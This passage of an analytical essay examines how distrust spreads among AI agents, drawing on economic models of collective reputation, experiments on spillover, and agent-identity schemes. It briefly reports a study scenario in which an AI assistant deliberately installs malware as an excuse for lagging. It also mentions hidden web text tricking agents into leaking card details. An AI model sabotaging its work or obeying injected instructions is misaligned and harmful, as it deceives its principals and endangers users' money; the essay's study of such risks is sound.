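But even discovering every past offence doesn't expose cheats who have just arrived, because they have none. In the example, the low-trust state can survive even at x = 1, because 4.2 of the 42 cheats are newcomers with empty records, and they make up 6.8% of the agents that look clean. To exclude them, the counterparty would also need to know how much good conduct lies behind a clean record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this in its model of markets for AI agents. Each agent has a reputation level and a separate measure of maturity, meaning how much evidence supports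 the level, and both bring it more business.

Tirole also suggests that forgetting could change the result, since an agent whose old offences faded might find it worthwhile to become honest again. Some designs for AI agents include such fading. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents rate the services and tools they use. The researchers also tried rating agents on it. Cairn uses the Beta method of counting good and bad experiences, but gives older ones less weight.

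Fading old evidence improves a group's reputation only when new evidence of good behavior arrives. If a group has 5 harmful actions in 103, its rate is 4.85%, and halving both counts leaves that rate unchanged. But 50 new good actions then lower the estimate to 2.5%, compared with 3.3% without fading. In Tirole's model, the safer job keeps such evidence coming in during the period of distrust, so a site's operators learn more by giving agents limited access than by shutting them out.

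### When conditions keep changing

In Tirole's model, agents can never clear their names, and their environment changes only once. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) drops both assumptions. Each worker has a good or bad record, which any job can change in either direction. Some workers never make an effort. The others, whom Levin calls productive, make an effort if it is worthwhile, and employers pay according to how much effort they expect.

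Levin uses doctors to illustrate the link between one worker's incentives and the conduct of the rest. If patients believe that only careless doctors face malpractice suits, a suit is very damaging, so doctors take care to avoid one. If patients think that suits happen to all doctors, a suit does little damage, so doctors have little reason to be careful.

When conditions are stable, Levin finds up to three steady states. Suppose half the workers are productive. A worker who makes an effort has a 95% chance of keeping a good record and a 30% chance of repairing a bad one. For a worker who doesn't, the chances are 50% and 10%.

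- If productive workers always make an effort, 86% of them have good records at any time. A worker with a good record is productive with probability 84%, so employers pay more for one.
- If they make an effort only to keep a good record, 67% have one. Those who lose it give up until luck restores it.
- If they never make an effort, 17% have good records, the same share as among unproductive workers. A good record then carries no information and earns no extra pay.

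Levin then lets the cost of effort drift up and down at random. Under some further assumptions, self-confirming beliefs can then no longer support more than one pattern of behavior. The main assumption is that the cost sometimes falls so low that every productive worker makes an effort whatever the others do, and sometimes rises so high that none does. Working back from those extremes shows that productive workers make an effort when the cost is below a threshold, which is higher when the group's reputation is better.

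Suppose operators with a good collective reputation keep taking care until it costs 20 cents per action, while operators with a bad one start only when it costs less than 5 cents. At 10 cents, the first group would keep taking care and the second still would not. A vendor that cut the cost of testing agents from 15 cents to 10 would therefore not change the second group's conduct, though a cut to 4 cents would. Over time, that group's better conduct would improve its reputation and raise the cost at which it stops taking care, so it could continue even if costs later rose.

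Levin shows that the same mechanism can prolong statistical discrimination. In his model, workers decide once whether to train, before they enter the job market, and employers see only a noisy sign of their skill. If training has long been expensive for one group, most of its job seekers are unskilled. Employers therefore give little weight to a good test result from that group, and a modest subsidy isn't enough to get the next cohort to train. A sudden change of beliefs can't end this pattern in the model, which implies that the subsidy may have to be large. The persistence also depends on employers being unable to tell exactly when an applicant trained, which leads them to judge new entrants partly by earlier ones.

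### Agents that last months instead of years

Neither Tirole nor Levin wrote about software, so applying their models to AI agents is inference. The most obvious difference is that officials may stay in their posts for decades, whereas developers replace AI models within months. Tirole notes that the trap occurs only if agents don't leave too fast. The table repeats the example with three average lifetimes and changes nothing else.

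| Average life of an agent | First month in which trust can return | Chance that a newcomer is still in use then | W at which newcomers would stay honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 months | 173 | 18% | 63.5 |
| 10 months | 17 | 19% | 12.7 |
| 2 months | 3 | 25% | 8.2 |

The last column shows how much the valuable job must be worth, relative to a monthly gain of 1 from cheating, before a newcomer would stay honest while waiting for trust to return. Shorter lives weaken the trap considerably, mostly when they fall from years to months. Going from ten months to two has less effect because, although trust returns sooner, the newcomer is less likely to be around to benefit. Because short-lived agents have less time to benefit, honesty is also harder to sustain in normal times. Without any scandal, W must be at least 2.0 in the first row and 4.0 in the last.

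These figures apply if the agent makes the decisions, but in practice an operator does, and it usually outlasts its agents. If counterparties keep their records on operators, the operator's lifetime is the one that matters. An operator that updates its model every two months but stays in business for eight years would then belong in the first row of the table instead of the last.

Replacement also helps only if the new agents differ from the old. In Tirole's model, newcomers have clean records and their types are drawn afresh. But a new version of an AI model often has the same developer and much the same training, so it may have inherited the fault that caused the trouble. It is therefore reasonable for counterparties to carry some of their distrust over to the new version.

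However, counterparties often can't tell a new agent from an old one, which helps a bad reputation last. A shop normally can't see from an order whether the software behind it was released before or after a scandal. In the example, this ignorance causes most of the harm. If newcomers could prove that they arrived after the bad month, counterparties could judge them as a separate group. Only 2% of that group are certain to cheat, which is below the limit. Counterparties that expected the opportunists among the newcomers to be honest could offer newcomers the valuable job at once, and with the reward so near, the opportunists would gain more from honesty than from cheating.

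The proof that an agent is new would have to rule out old agents posing as new ones. In Tirole's model, agents leave by chance and can't arrange their own replacement. But as Gatta and colleagues point out, whoever controls an AI agent may be able to abandon its identity after misconduct and easily return under another. If the agents that caused the scandal can return this way, a recent arrival date is no evidence of innocence, and honest newcomers will again be suspected because of what older agents did.

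## Measuring how far distrust spreads from one agent to others

When a shop hears that one agent has misbehaved, it must decide how much to count the incident against the others. The earlier calculation simply assumed that it counts as half an incident. Experiments since 2022 give some idea of what people do, and one from 2026 tests how AI agents react when another agent fails.

Measuring how far distrust spreads requires comparing people who learn of the misconduct with similar people who don't, and some of the best-known experiments lack this comparison.

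### Mistakes by government algorithms

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2022) reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read that the state of Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The other experiments varied the public service and the participants.

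| Story and participants | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Consumer complaints, online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

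The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. At 0.35, a random participant who read about an algorithm has roughly a 60% chance of giving a higher rating than one who read about a person. Technology workers reacted like everyone else, and in the unemployment experiment a participant's score on a 16-question test about AI made no difference.

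Longoni and colleagues argue that failures spread further among algorithms than among people because people think algorithms are more alike. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do such work at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people who do it at 4.46. In a further experiment, some participants also read that states use different contractors, so that "it would be hard to group these algorithms in one homogeneous group." They rated the second algorithm 4.64, while participants who did not read this note rated it 5.28. The 4.64 rating was no longer significantly different from the 4.45 for a person.

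This result is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, because the note should not have affected such a dislike. But the note comes close to an instruction not to generalise. An operator could truthfully make the same argument only if its agent differed from the one that failed.

Human oversight also removed the difference. After an algorithm's failure, participants rated another algorithm 5.39 if it decided alone and 4.30 if it assisted a person who made the final decision. After a person's failure, participants rated another person who decided alone 4.60. Participants may have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, in which case the lower rating would reflect confidence in the check rather than weaker spillover. Either way, an operator's agent may suffer less from another agent's failure if it asks its user before it pays.

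The weakness of these experiments is that every participant read about a failure. Participants expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but some of that difference may have existed before they read anything. In several experiments, including the one on unemployment benefits, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong. This reduces the problem, but the experiments still lack a comparison with people who hadn't read about a failure.

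Participants also said they would be less willing to use the service. Parents rated how likely they were to apply for family benefits in their own state, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). The average was 3.97 if an algorithm had failed elsewhere and their state also used an algorithm, and 2.93 if a person had failed elsewhere and their state also used a person.

### Deliberate misconduct by an AI assistant

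*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the missing comparison. In its story, an office assistant either installs malicious software on purpose, to have an excuse for falling behind, or installs ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how likely the assistant and its group were to act immorally.

In an experiment with 720 people, the assistant was an unnamed chatbot or human, and the group was chatbot or human assistants. In another, with 684 people, the assistant was called Ezal, and the group was AIs or humans in general. The last column of the table shows the rise in the group's rating divided by the rise in the culprit's.

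| Culprit and group | Culprit: harmless → harmful act | Group: harmless → harmful act | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot; chatbot assistants | 2.63 → 4.53 | 2.74 → 3.93 | 63% |
| Human; human assistants | 2.67 → 5.30 | 2.67 → 3.49 | 31% |
| AI named Ezal; all AIs | 2.38 → 5.17 | 2.51 → 3.61 | 39% |
| Human named Ezal; all humans | 2.70 → 5.58 | 4.05 → 4.15 | 3% |

The share passed on is similar to the fraction a shop needs to decide how much one agent's incident should count against another, although a seven-point rating does not measure a rate of harm. By this measure, one AI's sabotage counted about two-fifths as much against all AIs as against the AI that committed it. The small rise for humans in general was not statistically significant.

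The "double standard" in the title refers to how much the ratings changed. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally (3.61 against 4.15). Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience of AIs to have a settled view of them. Their explanation fits the Beta calculation, in which incidents matter more for a group with a short record. If inexperience is the cause, spillover among agents should shrink as people deal with more of them.

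Giving the AI a name did not stop distrust from spreading. It is unclear whether the name reduced the spread, because the experiment with names also widened the group and asked everyone to rate both AIs and humans.

The two teams' results also differ for narrow groups. Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference in spillover between chatbot assistants and human assistants, perhaps because people see human assistants as fairly alike too. But Longoni and colleagues also used a narrow human group in their stories, employees who calculate benefits, and distrust still spread more among algorithms than among those employees. This may be because their stories described mistakes rather than sabotage, but neither team tested that.

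### From one algorithm, or one task, to the next

Distrust can also spread to systems that do different work. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), people used several algorithms for different tasks. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the study found that after one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use unrelated ones. *One Bad Apple* proposes that people lost "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly their confidence in what they and AI can achieve together. If so, proof that an agent differs technically from the one that failed would help only partly, because the user has lost confidence in working with AI in general.

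Biswas and colleagues then studied a single AI system that did three jobs. Their 240 participants each worked through ten grammar checks, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in random order. A script made the AI right on 30% of the grammar checks, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

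Participants carried part of their estimates from one task into the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treat any carry-over as an error, since the tasks were unrelated. That standard is strict, because a system's results on one task can be reasonable evidence of its general quality. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

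Within each task, participants changed their estimates too little, moving on average 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule, the standard for rational updating, would have moved them. To calculate the Bayesian change, the researchers inferred from each person's answers how firmly they held their first estimate.

An experiment with money also suggests that people react only mildly to an AI's errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate shown, that chance would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents,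 but average bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their own ability as much as the AI's.

The kind of error may matter as well as the number of errors. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, and that the resulting false beliefs can persist after many observations. An agent that fails at something a child could do may therefore alarm people more than its record justifies. But Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in average bids between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents).

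### How people can overreact and underreact at once

People in these experiments seem to change their minds too slowly and to generalise too readily. These findings are compatible because a person first decides how much worse to think of the culprit, and then how much of that change to apply to others.

Suppose an incident justifies raising the expected rate of harm from the culprit by d. For another agent it justifies a rise of r × d, where r is 0 if the two have nothing relevant in common and 1 if they are identical in every way that matters. A person who updates at a fraction u of the proper rate raises the culprit's rate by only u × d. If that person passes on a share s of the change, the other agent's expected rate rises by s × u × d. The reaction to the other agent is too strong when

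s × u > r.

Take u = 0.52 from Biswas and colleagues and s = 0.39 from Manoli and colleagues, so that s × u is about 0.2. The numbers come from different tasks and scales, so the combination is only an illustration. If the incident justifies a rise of 10 percentage points for the culprit, the results are:

| Agent | Justified rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 10 points | 5.2 points |
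| Close copy of the culprit (r = 0.8) | 8 points | 2 points |
| Agent with a little in common (r = 0.2) | 2 points | 2 points |
| Nearly unrelated agent (r = 0.05) | 0.5 points | 2 points |

The same person trusts the culprit and its close copy too much and the nearly unrelated agent too little. Counterparties need to distinguish the copy from the unrelated agent, because telling them to react less to incidents would help the unrelated agent but make them trust the copy even more.

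Slow updating also delays the recovery of trust. Suppose a shop's opinion of agents rests on the equivalent of 100 past actions and is now too low. If the shop followed Bayes' rule, seeing another 100 actions would close half the gap between its opinion and the truth. If it always moved half as far as the rule requires, it would need to see about 300.

### When the counterparty is an AI agent

Agents increasingly rely on one another's work, so they must decide which agents to trust. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures that trust by how much agents pay to check a teammate.

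Four players need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each player knows the puzzle behind one part. For the other parts, they can see who has endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In every round, a player may pass, pay one coin to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a player at random. Players start with four coins and keep what is left if they escape. Checking an answer therefore uses up coins and time, but a player who trusts a wrong answer can die.

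Copies of the model under test play A, B and C. A script plays D and determines when D gives a wrong answer. The other players aren't told about D's mistakes and have to infer them from a check that gives a different answer or from a volunteer's death. Chen compares players that remember earlier games with players that don't.

When D was always right, the four more capable models checked much less with memory than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.3 to 2.2, GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2.6 to 0.6. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all.

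Chen then made D fail once, in the first of 11 games. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused on D, aiming 48% and 28% of their checks at it, compared with 7% and 3% for the same models without memory. Opus and Sonnet still aimed about a quarter of their checks at D, as they would if they checked everyone equally. Chen describes this as rechecking the whole team.

Those shares don't show how many extra checks the innocent teammates attracted. Multiplying them by the total number of checks gives an estimate:

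| Checks per game | On innocents, D always right | On innocents, D failed once | On D, always right | On D, failed once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

On this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest spillover even though it singled out D. It made 1.4 extra checks per game on the three innocent players in total, and 0.8 on D. Sonnet's checking barely differed from its checking of a team that had never failed. The samples are very small, with ten runs for each pattern of failure and five for the reliable D, and the reliable runs also differed in length. These estimates give reason to doubt a simple division into models that blame the culprit and models that blame everyone, but they don't establish a new ranking.

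Some rechecking of innocents may also be sensible, because the players had to work out who had failed. The results for repeated failures fit that explanation. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen concludes that clustered failures leave more suspicion than scattered ones, perhaps because D being unreliable easily explains two failures in a row.

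However, the total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so more checks of D meant fewer checks of everyone else. Opus made about 1.1 checks of innocent teammates per game after the clustered failures and 1.4 after the scattered ones, while Sonnet made 0.9 and 1.6, respectively. A well-behaved agent may therefore suffer less from an obvious repeat offender than from occasional failures that nobody can trace.

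Trust returned slowly. Players checked less as D kept giving right answers, but for most models, checking did not fall to the level seen in teams with a reliable D within the 11 games. When D had three good games before failing twice in a row, Opus aimed 39% of its last checks at D, compared with 55% when the failures came at the start. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 92% after a good start and 82% when the failures came first.

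Checking everyone was no safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and scored worst in all six scenarios, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. This result depends on the game's rule that punishes delay, and a bank reviewing a transfer may be penalized less for waiting.

### What happens in real software projects

Some of the best field evidence on agents comes from open-source software. Contributors, including agents, submit proposed code changes called pull requests, and maintainers decide in public whether to merge them into the project.

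*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that within the same projects, maintainers merged pull requests from declared agents less often than those from humans for nearly every type of change. They did not do this with pull requests from undeclared agents. Maintainers may review declared agents' work more strictly, which would be a group penalty, or developers may supervise those agents less, which would make the work worse.

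*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents' and people's fixes for slow software. Once a reviewer had approved a fix, maintainers merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's, so the gap in acceptance arises at approval. In one project, maintainers merged a deletion under a human's name after the same deletion had stalled under a bot's account. When agents submit work through bot accounts, projects accept more from those with which they already have a good record, as Aigner and Cain's formula predicts.

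Individual reviewers also become more accepting of agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate for agents' pull requests was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human work fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. They may have learned that agents' work was better than they had feared, or they may have stopped looking closely. Less careful review would be bad for a project, even though it helps agents get their work accepted.

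*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports signs that maintainers reject agents' contributions faster and warns that agents which abandon their pull requests could provoke blanket bans. It presents this "bot bias" only as a possibility.

None of these studies measures how one agent's misconduct affects the treatment of another, but the data to do so may exist. Maintainers use the word "slop" for worthless AI contributions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that slop rose sharply after mid-2025, but identified it in only 76 of 10,000 projects. A researcher could compare how maintainers treated careful agents before and after their projects received their first slop, using similar projects without slop as a control group.

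### How far the results apply

Longoni and colleagues and Manoli and colleagues asked participants for their opinions right after a short story. Participants lost nothing if they were wrong, and nobody asked them again a month later. The Manoli team also excluded about 18% of its recruits, mostly for failing simple questions such as whether the assistant was an AI. A bank's security team might generalise less from one agent to others, because it knows more, has money at stake and can consult its own records. But it might instead generalise more, because its staff are blamed for incidents and get little credit for good transactions.

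The AI in the earliest experiments was a program that calculated benefits. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user must also judge whether it should have acted. None of these experiments measures whether distrust of unauthorised actions spreads further than distrust of wrong answers. Chen's players do act, but their puzzles are simple arithmetic, and newer models have overtaken all six that Chen tested.

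A counterparty shouldn't simply adopt 39%, or any other share from these experiments, as its own rule, because the share will depend on the kind of harm and on how much the agents have in common.

### Measuring spillover in one's own traffic

A shop can estimate its own spillover when an incident with one agent becomes public. It first fixes the date and a period on either side, say four weeks, before looking at the results. Then it compares refusals of all the other agents with refusals of human customers:

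spillover = (change in agents' refusal rate) − (change in people's refusal rate).

Subtracting the change in a shop's refusal rate for people from the change for other agents removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a seasonal rise in fraud. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 10% to 18% for other agents and from 4% to 5% for people. The spillover is 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points. If the rate for the culprit rises from 10% to 50%, its increase by the same method is 39 points, so the spillover is about 18% of the culprit's increase.

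The shop should include only operators that sent it orders in both periods, because careful operators may withdraw after a scandal and leave a worse group behind. It should also repeat the calculation for dates without an incident. If differences of 7 points are common for those dates too, the result may be due to chance.

This shows how strongly the shop reacted, but not whether the reaction was justified. To judge that, the shop needs to know how often the other agents' orders are harmful, which it can't learn from orders it refuses. It can instead accept a small random sample of the low-value orders it would normally refuse. With the earlier figures (6% of orders harmful, a gain of $6 on each harmless order and a loss of $120 on each harmful one), the shop would lose about $1,560 overall on 1,000 such orders and would measure the rate of harm to within about 1.5 percentage points. If it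 samples routinely, it can see whether harm from other agents rises when one agent fails. Separating the results for agents that share the culprit's model, its operator or neither would show which of them deserve the extra suspicion.

An operator can't see how a shop treats other agents, but it can ask a few shops to let their reviewers take part in an experiment. A random half of the reviewers read about an incident with another company's agent, and the rest read about an uneventful week with the same agent. All of them then accept or reject the same past orders with outcomes known to the operator, some from the operator's agent and some from people. They earn one point for accepting a good order and lose 20 for accepting a harmful one, so that their gains and losses are in the same proportion as the shop's.

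The operator compares how much the incident lowers acceptance of its agent's orders with how much it lowers acceptance of people's orders. The operator can also vary whether the report says that the two agents share a model, and test the reviewers again a month later to see how much of the effect remains. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 90% to 85%, the operator needs about 680 decisions on its agent's orders in each group, and more if each reviewer makes many of them.

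## Choosing what the reputation is attached to

When an agent's order goes wrong, the shop has to decide whose record to count it against. It could keep one record for all AI agents, or a separate record for each model developer, model, operator, user or instance (a single running copy of an agent).

| Record kept on | What it reveals | Who can change the behaviour | Who takes undeserved blame |
|---|---|---|---|
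| All agents | The average risk of accepting an agent | Nobody alone, except a very large operator | Every careful operator and user |
| Model | Faults that all copies of the model share | The developer | Operators whose safeguards catch the fault |
| Developer | How carefully a company trains and tests its models | The developer | Operators and users of its sound models |
| Operator | How well a company restricts its agent and screens its users | The operator | Careful users of the same service |
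| User | What one person or firm uses agents for | The user | Users whose agent ignored their instructions |
| Instance | What happened in one session | Whoever can stop or correct it | Hardly anyone |

Suppose the agent from the earlier example orders the shoes in size 43 instead of 42. If the model misreads European size charts, other agents built on it will probably make the same mistake until the developer corrects it. If the operator removed the step where the agent asks the user to confirm, that operator's service is at fault. If instead the size was right but the user paid with a stolen card, the user is to blame, although a careful operator might have noticed.

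Keeping a record on each instance of an agent leads to almost no unfair blame, but the record is nearly useless as a reputation. The instance may exist for only a few minutes, so there are no later orders for the record to help predict, and the instance has nothing to lose. Its identifier is mainly useful for tracing a purchase or stopping an agent mid-task. A developer's record lasts much longer because it carries over from one model to the next. But a developer that publishes a model for download can't correct or recall the copies other companies run.

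### What a finer record is worth

With the same stakes as before, the shop gains 1 from a good action and loses 20 from a harmful one. It receives 1,000 requests, 500 each from operators A and B. Five of A's requests are harmful, as are 55 of B's. All 55 come from a few of B's accounts, which also send 5 good requests.

| What the shop accepts | Good | Harmful | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 940 | 60 | −260 |
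| Only A's requests | 495 | 5 | 395 |
| A's requests, and B's except those from the bad accounts | 935 | 5 | 835 |

With a single record for all agents, the shop refuses everyone, as before, because 6% is above its limit of 4.76%. With a record for each operator, it accepts A at 1% and refuses B at 11%. With a record for each user as well, it turns away only 5 good requests.

The total of 835 is correct only if the shop already knows which accounts are bad. In practice, suppose it blocks each bad account after the first harmful request. If 11 accounts sent the 55 harmful requests, the shop receives 11 of them and loses 220, while B's other users earn it 440. Admitting B is still worth 220, which brings the total to 615. But if 55 different accounts sent one harmful request each, blocking them afterwards prevents nothing, and the shop should refuse B altogether. The shop breaks even on B at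 22 bad accounts. A person who can return under a new account after each block counts as several bad accounts, so user records are much less useful where accounts are easy to replace.

New users are also hard to judge because they have no record, so the shop must fall back on the operator's average. In the Beta calculation, the shop can treat B's 11% as if it came from a certain number of past requests by the new user. If the average has the weight of 10 requests, the user needs 14 good ones in a row to get below the limit. With a weight of 1, the user needs only two. The low weight is right if B's users differ greatly, with a few criminals among many honest people, because a user's own conduct then predicts their future behavior much better than the average does. It would be a mistake, though, if criminals routinely made a couple of honest purchases first.

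B's new users need a chance to make those good requests. At a risk of 11%, the shop will at least break even on average if it stands to lose no more than about eight times what it stands to gain on each order. It could therefore let these users start with cheap goods that are hard to resell.

### When agents that share a model deserve shared blame

Suppose operators A and B use the same model. A record on the model shows 60 harmful requests in 1,000, so the shop refuses both operators and gives up the 395 it could have earned from A. Yet B's rate of harm is eleven times A's. Since they share a model, the difference must come from something they don't share, such as their users or safeguards.

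Blaming the model makes more sense when operators that share it get worse together. Suppose that after a developer updates a model, harmful requests rise from 1% to 8% at three operators that use the update, while operators on other models see no change. Since the three have different users and safeguards, the update is the likely cause. The shop would be right to refuse the new version from every operator, including those that have had no incident yet. It should make an exception for an operator with a safeguard that would have stopped the harm, and lift the refusal once the developer has fixed the fault.

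Some faults are especially likely to be shared by agents that use the same model. If hidden text on a web page tricks one agent into sending out card details, the same text will probably work on the others, unless their operators have added a defence.

Shared faults also make losses arrive together. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more fail that day is about 0.3%. If a shared fault makes them all fail together, the chance that all 100 fail that day is 1%. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but a small shop might not survive 100 fraudulent orders in one day. It may therefore want to cap the value of the orders it accepts from any one model, even one with a good record.

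*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. Models agreed substantially more often if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture, and also if they were individually more accurate. The paper notes that the link with accuracy could be innocent, since some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may prefer them.

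Models from different developers can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). It was 0.78 on the 414 questions that remained after removing those that might have leaked into the training data. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts cuts the variance of the error by 53% when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15% when it is 0.77.

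Some of that correlation would appear with any forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes them all wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from people who answered the same questions. More importantly, a bad forecast isn't misconduct. An agent may exceed its instructions because of the tools and permissions its operator gave it, and agents on the same model may have different ones.

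These results still give a shop a rough guide to how much to suspect other agents after a fault in one model. Agents on the same model deserve the most suspicion, agents on the developer's other models deserve less, and agents on other developers' models deserve a little. The results also matter to a shop that uses one AI model to screen orders placed by another, because the screening model may miss the same mistakes that the ordering model makes.

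A shop often can't keep records on models, because an order doesn't normally reveal which model produced it and an operator may use several. The shop then depends on operators to disclose the model, and needs a way to check that they are telling the truth.

### From instance identifiers to signed requests

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Someone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to find out, for example, whether the system had a safety certificate or whom to contact to shut it down. They compared this to an identifier for one Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other 747s. Even if an instance is too short-lived to have a reputation of its own, its identifier can point to longer-lasting records on the model and the operator.

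*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) gives the user a larger role. Under its scheme, a shop could verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

Companies have since built parts of these schemes, starting with ways to identify the operator. With Web Bot Auth, a company cryptographically signs its agents' or crawlers' requests so that a site can check that they came from that company. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), OpenAI, Google, Amazon's AWS and Cloudflare sign requests from their platforms. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category, "signed agents", for agents that take instructions from individual users, so that sites can write rules for them. These signatures let the shop tell A's requests from B's, but not B's honest users from its criminals.

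The payment protocol x402 can help sellers tell users apart. Tech Policy Press explains that an agent asking for a paid resource presents credentials from a digital wallet, and that the wallet's signature shows which user authorised the agent. The protocol had processed more than 75 million transactions by December 2025. A seller can recognise a returning wallet, but the wallet is not necessarily tied to a name, and a user with a bad record may be able to open another.

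### Cloudflare's case for holding users to account

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare published *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, a position paper by Bryan Becker on agents that run on an operator's machines. Rijo reports that the paper rests on an "Intermediation Principle", under which the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's responsibility for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation." A site should therefore be able to recognise a good customer, and hold a bad one to account, as if that person had visited without an agent.

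Becker wants sites to be able to hold the agent and its operator to account too, because agents, unlike people, can run around the clock, work in parallel and keep going through delays that would make a person give up. The shop needs B's record as well as the records of B's users, because blocking one user at a time would do little to protect it if B's agent sent 10,000 requests in a minute.

The paper also argues that refusing intermediaries is becoming impractical. A site could once block VPNs, services that hide a visitor's network address, and ask people to switch them off. Becker expects this approach to stop working when most traffic comes from agents, but doesn't estimate their current share or when they might become the majority.

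The paper sets out a four-level scale of user identity and describes three controls available to Cloudflare's customers that week. Customers could see which agents visited, block some agents only on pages with advertisements, and act against one abusive user without blocking the agent's other users.

The control over individual users relies on the Hashed User ID, a fixed code that Cloudflare makes by passing a username through a hash function. The code is hard to turn back into the name, and it is different for each domain, so two shops can't match their customers by comparing codes. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Account Abuse Protection*, a site can use the code in its security rules. In the example, the shop could block the codes behind B's 55 harmful requests and still accept the other 440. But guest buyers enter no username, so the method suits shops that require an account.

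Cloudflare sells these controls, so it gains if sites decide they need to manage users individually. For a limited period, it offered the Hashed User ID at no extra cost to businesses that already paid for its enterprise bot-management service. Before paying for such a tool, a site can check its own records to see whether a few accounts cause most of the harm.

Becker's paper also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take the work on agent identity to standards bodies, including the IETF. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the members. It is therefore unclear whether the operators whose agents would have to carry this information support the plan.

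### What users lose

A record detailed enough to clear a careful user of blame can also be used to track that user. *Private Again* gives the example of someone who buys a book on a stigmatised topic. The search is tied to an account, the order to a name, the payment to a card and the parcel to a home address. Each trace reveals little, but together they form a lasting profile that can affect the prices and products the person sees later. The article cites a 2012 Wall Street Journal investigation that found Staples.com varied its prices according to where a visitor seemed to be and how close rival stores were.

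An agent can break up the profile by paying with a single-use card and sending the parcel to a locker. But *Private Again* concedes that this protection may fail if a seller can link one session to another. A record on a user requires that link. Using a different code on each site reduces the danger, because sellers can't use the codes to combine a person's purchases. But a single shop can still notice that a regular customer never compares prices and charge that customer more.

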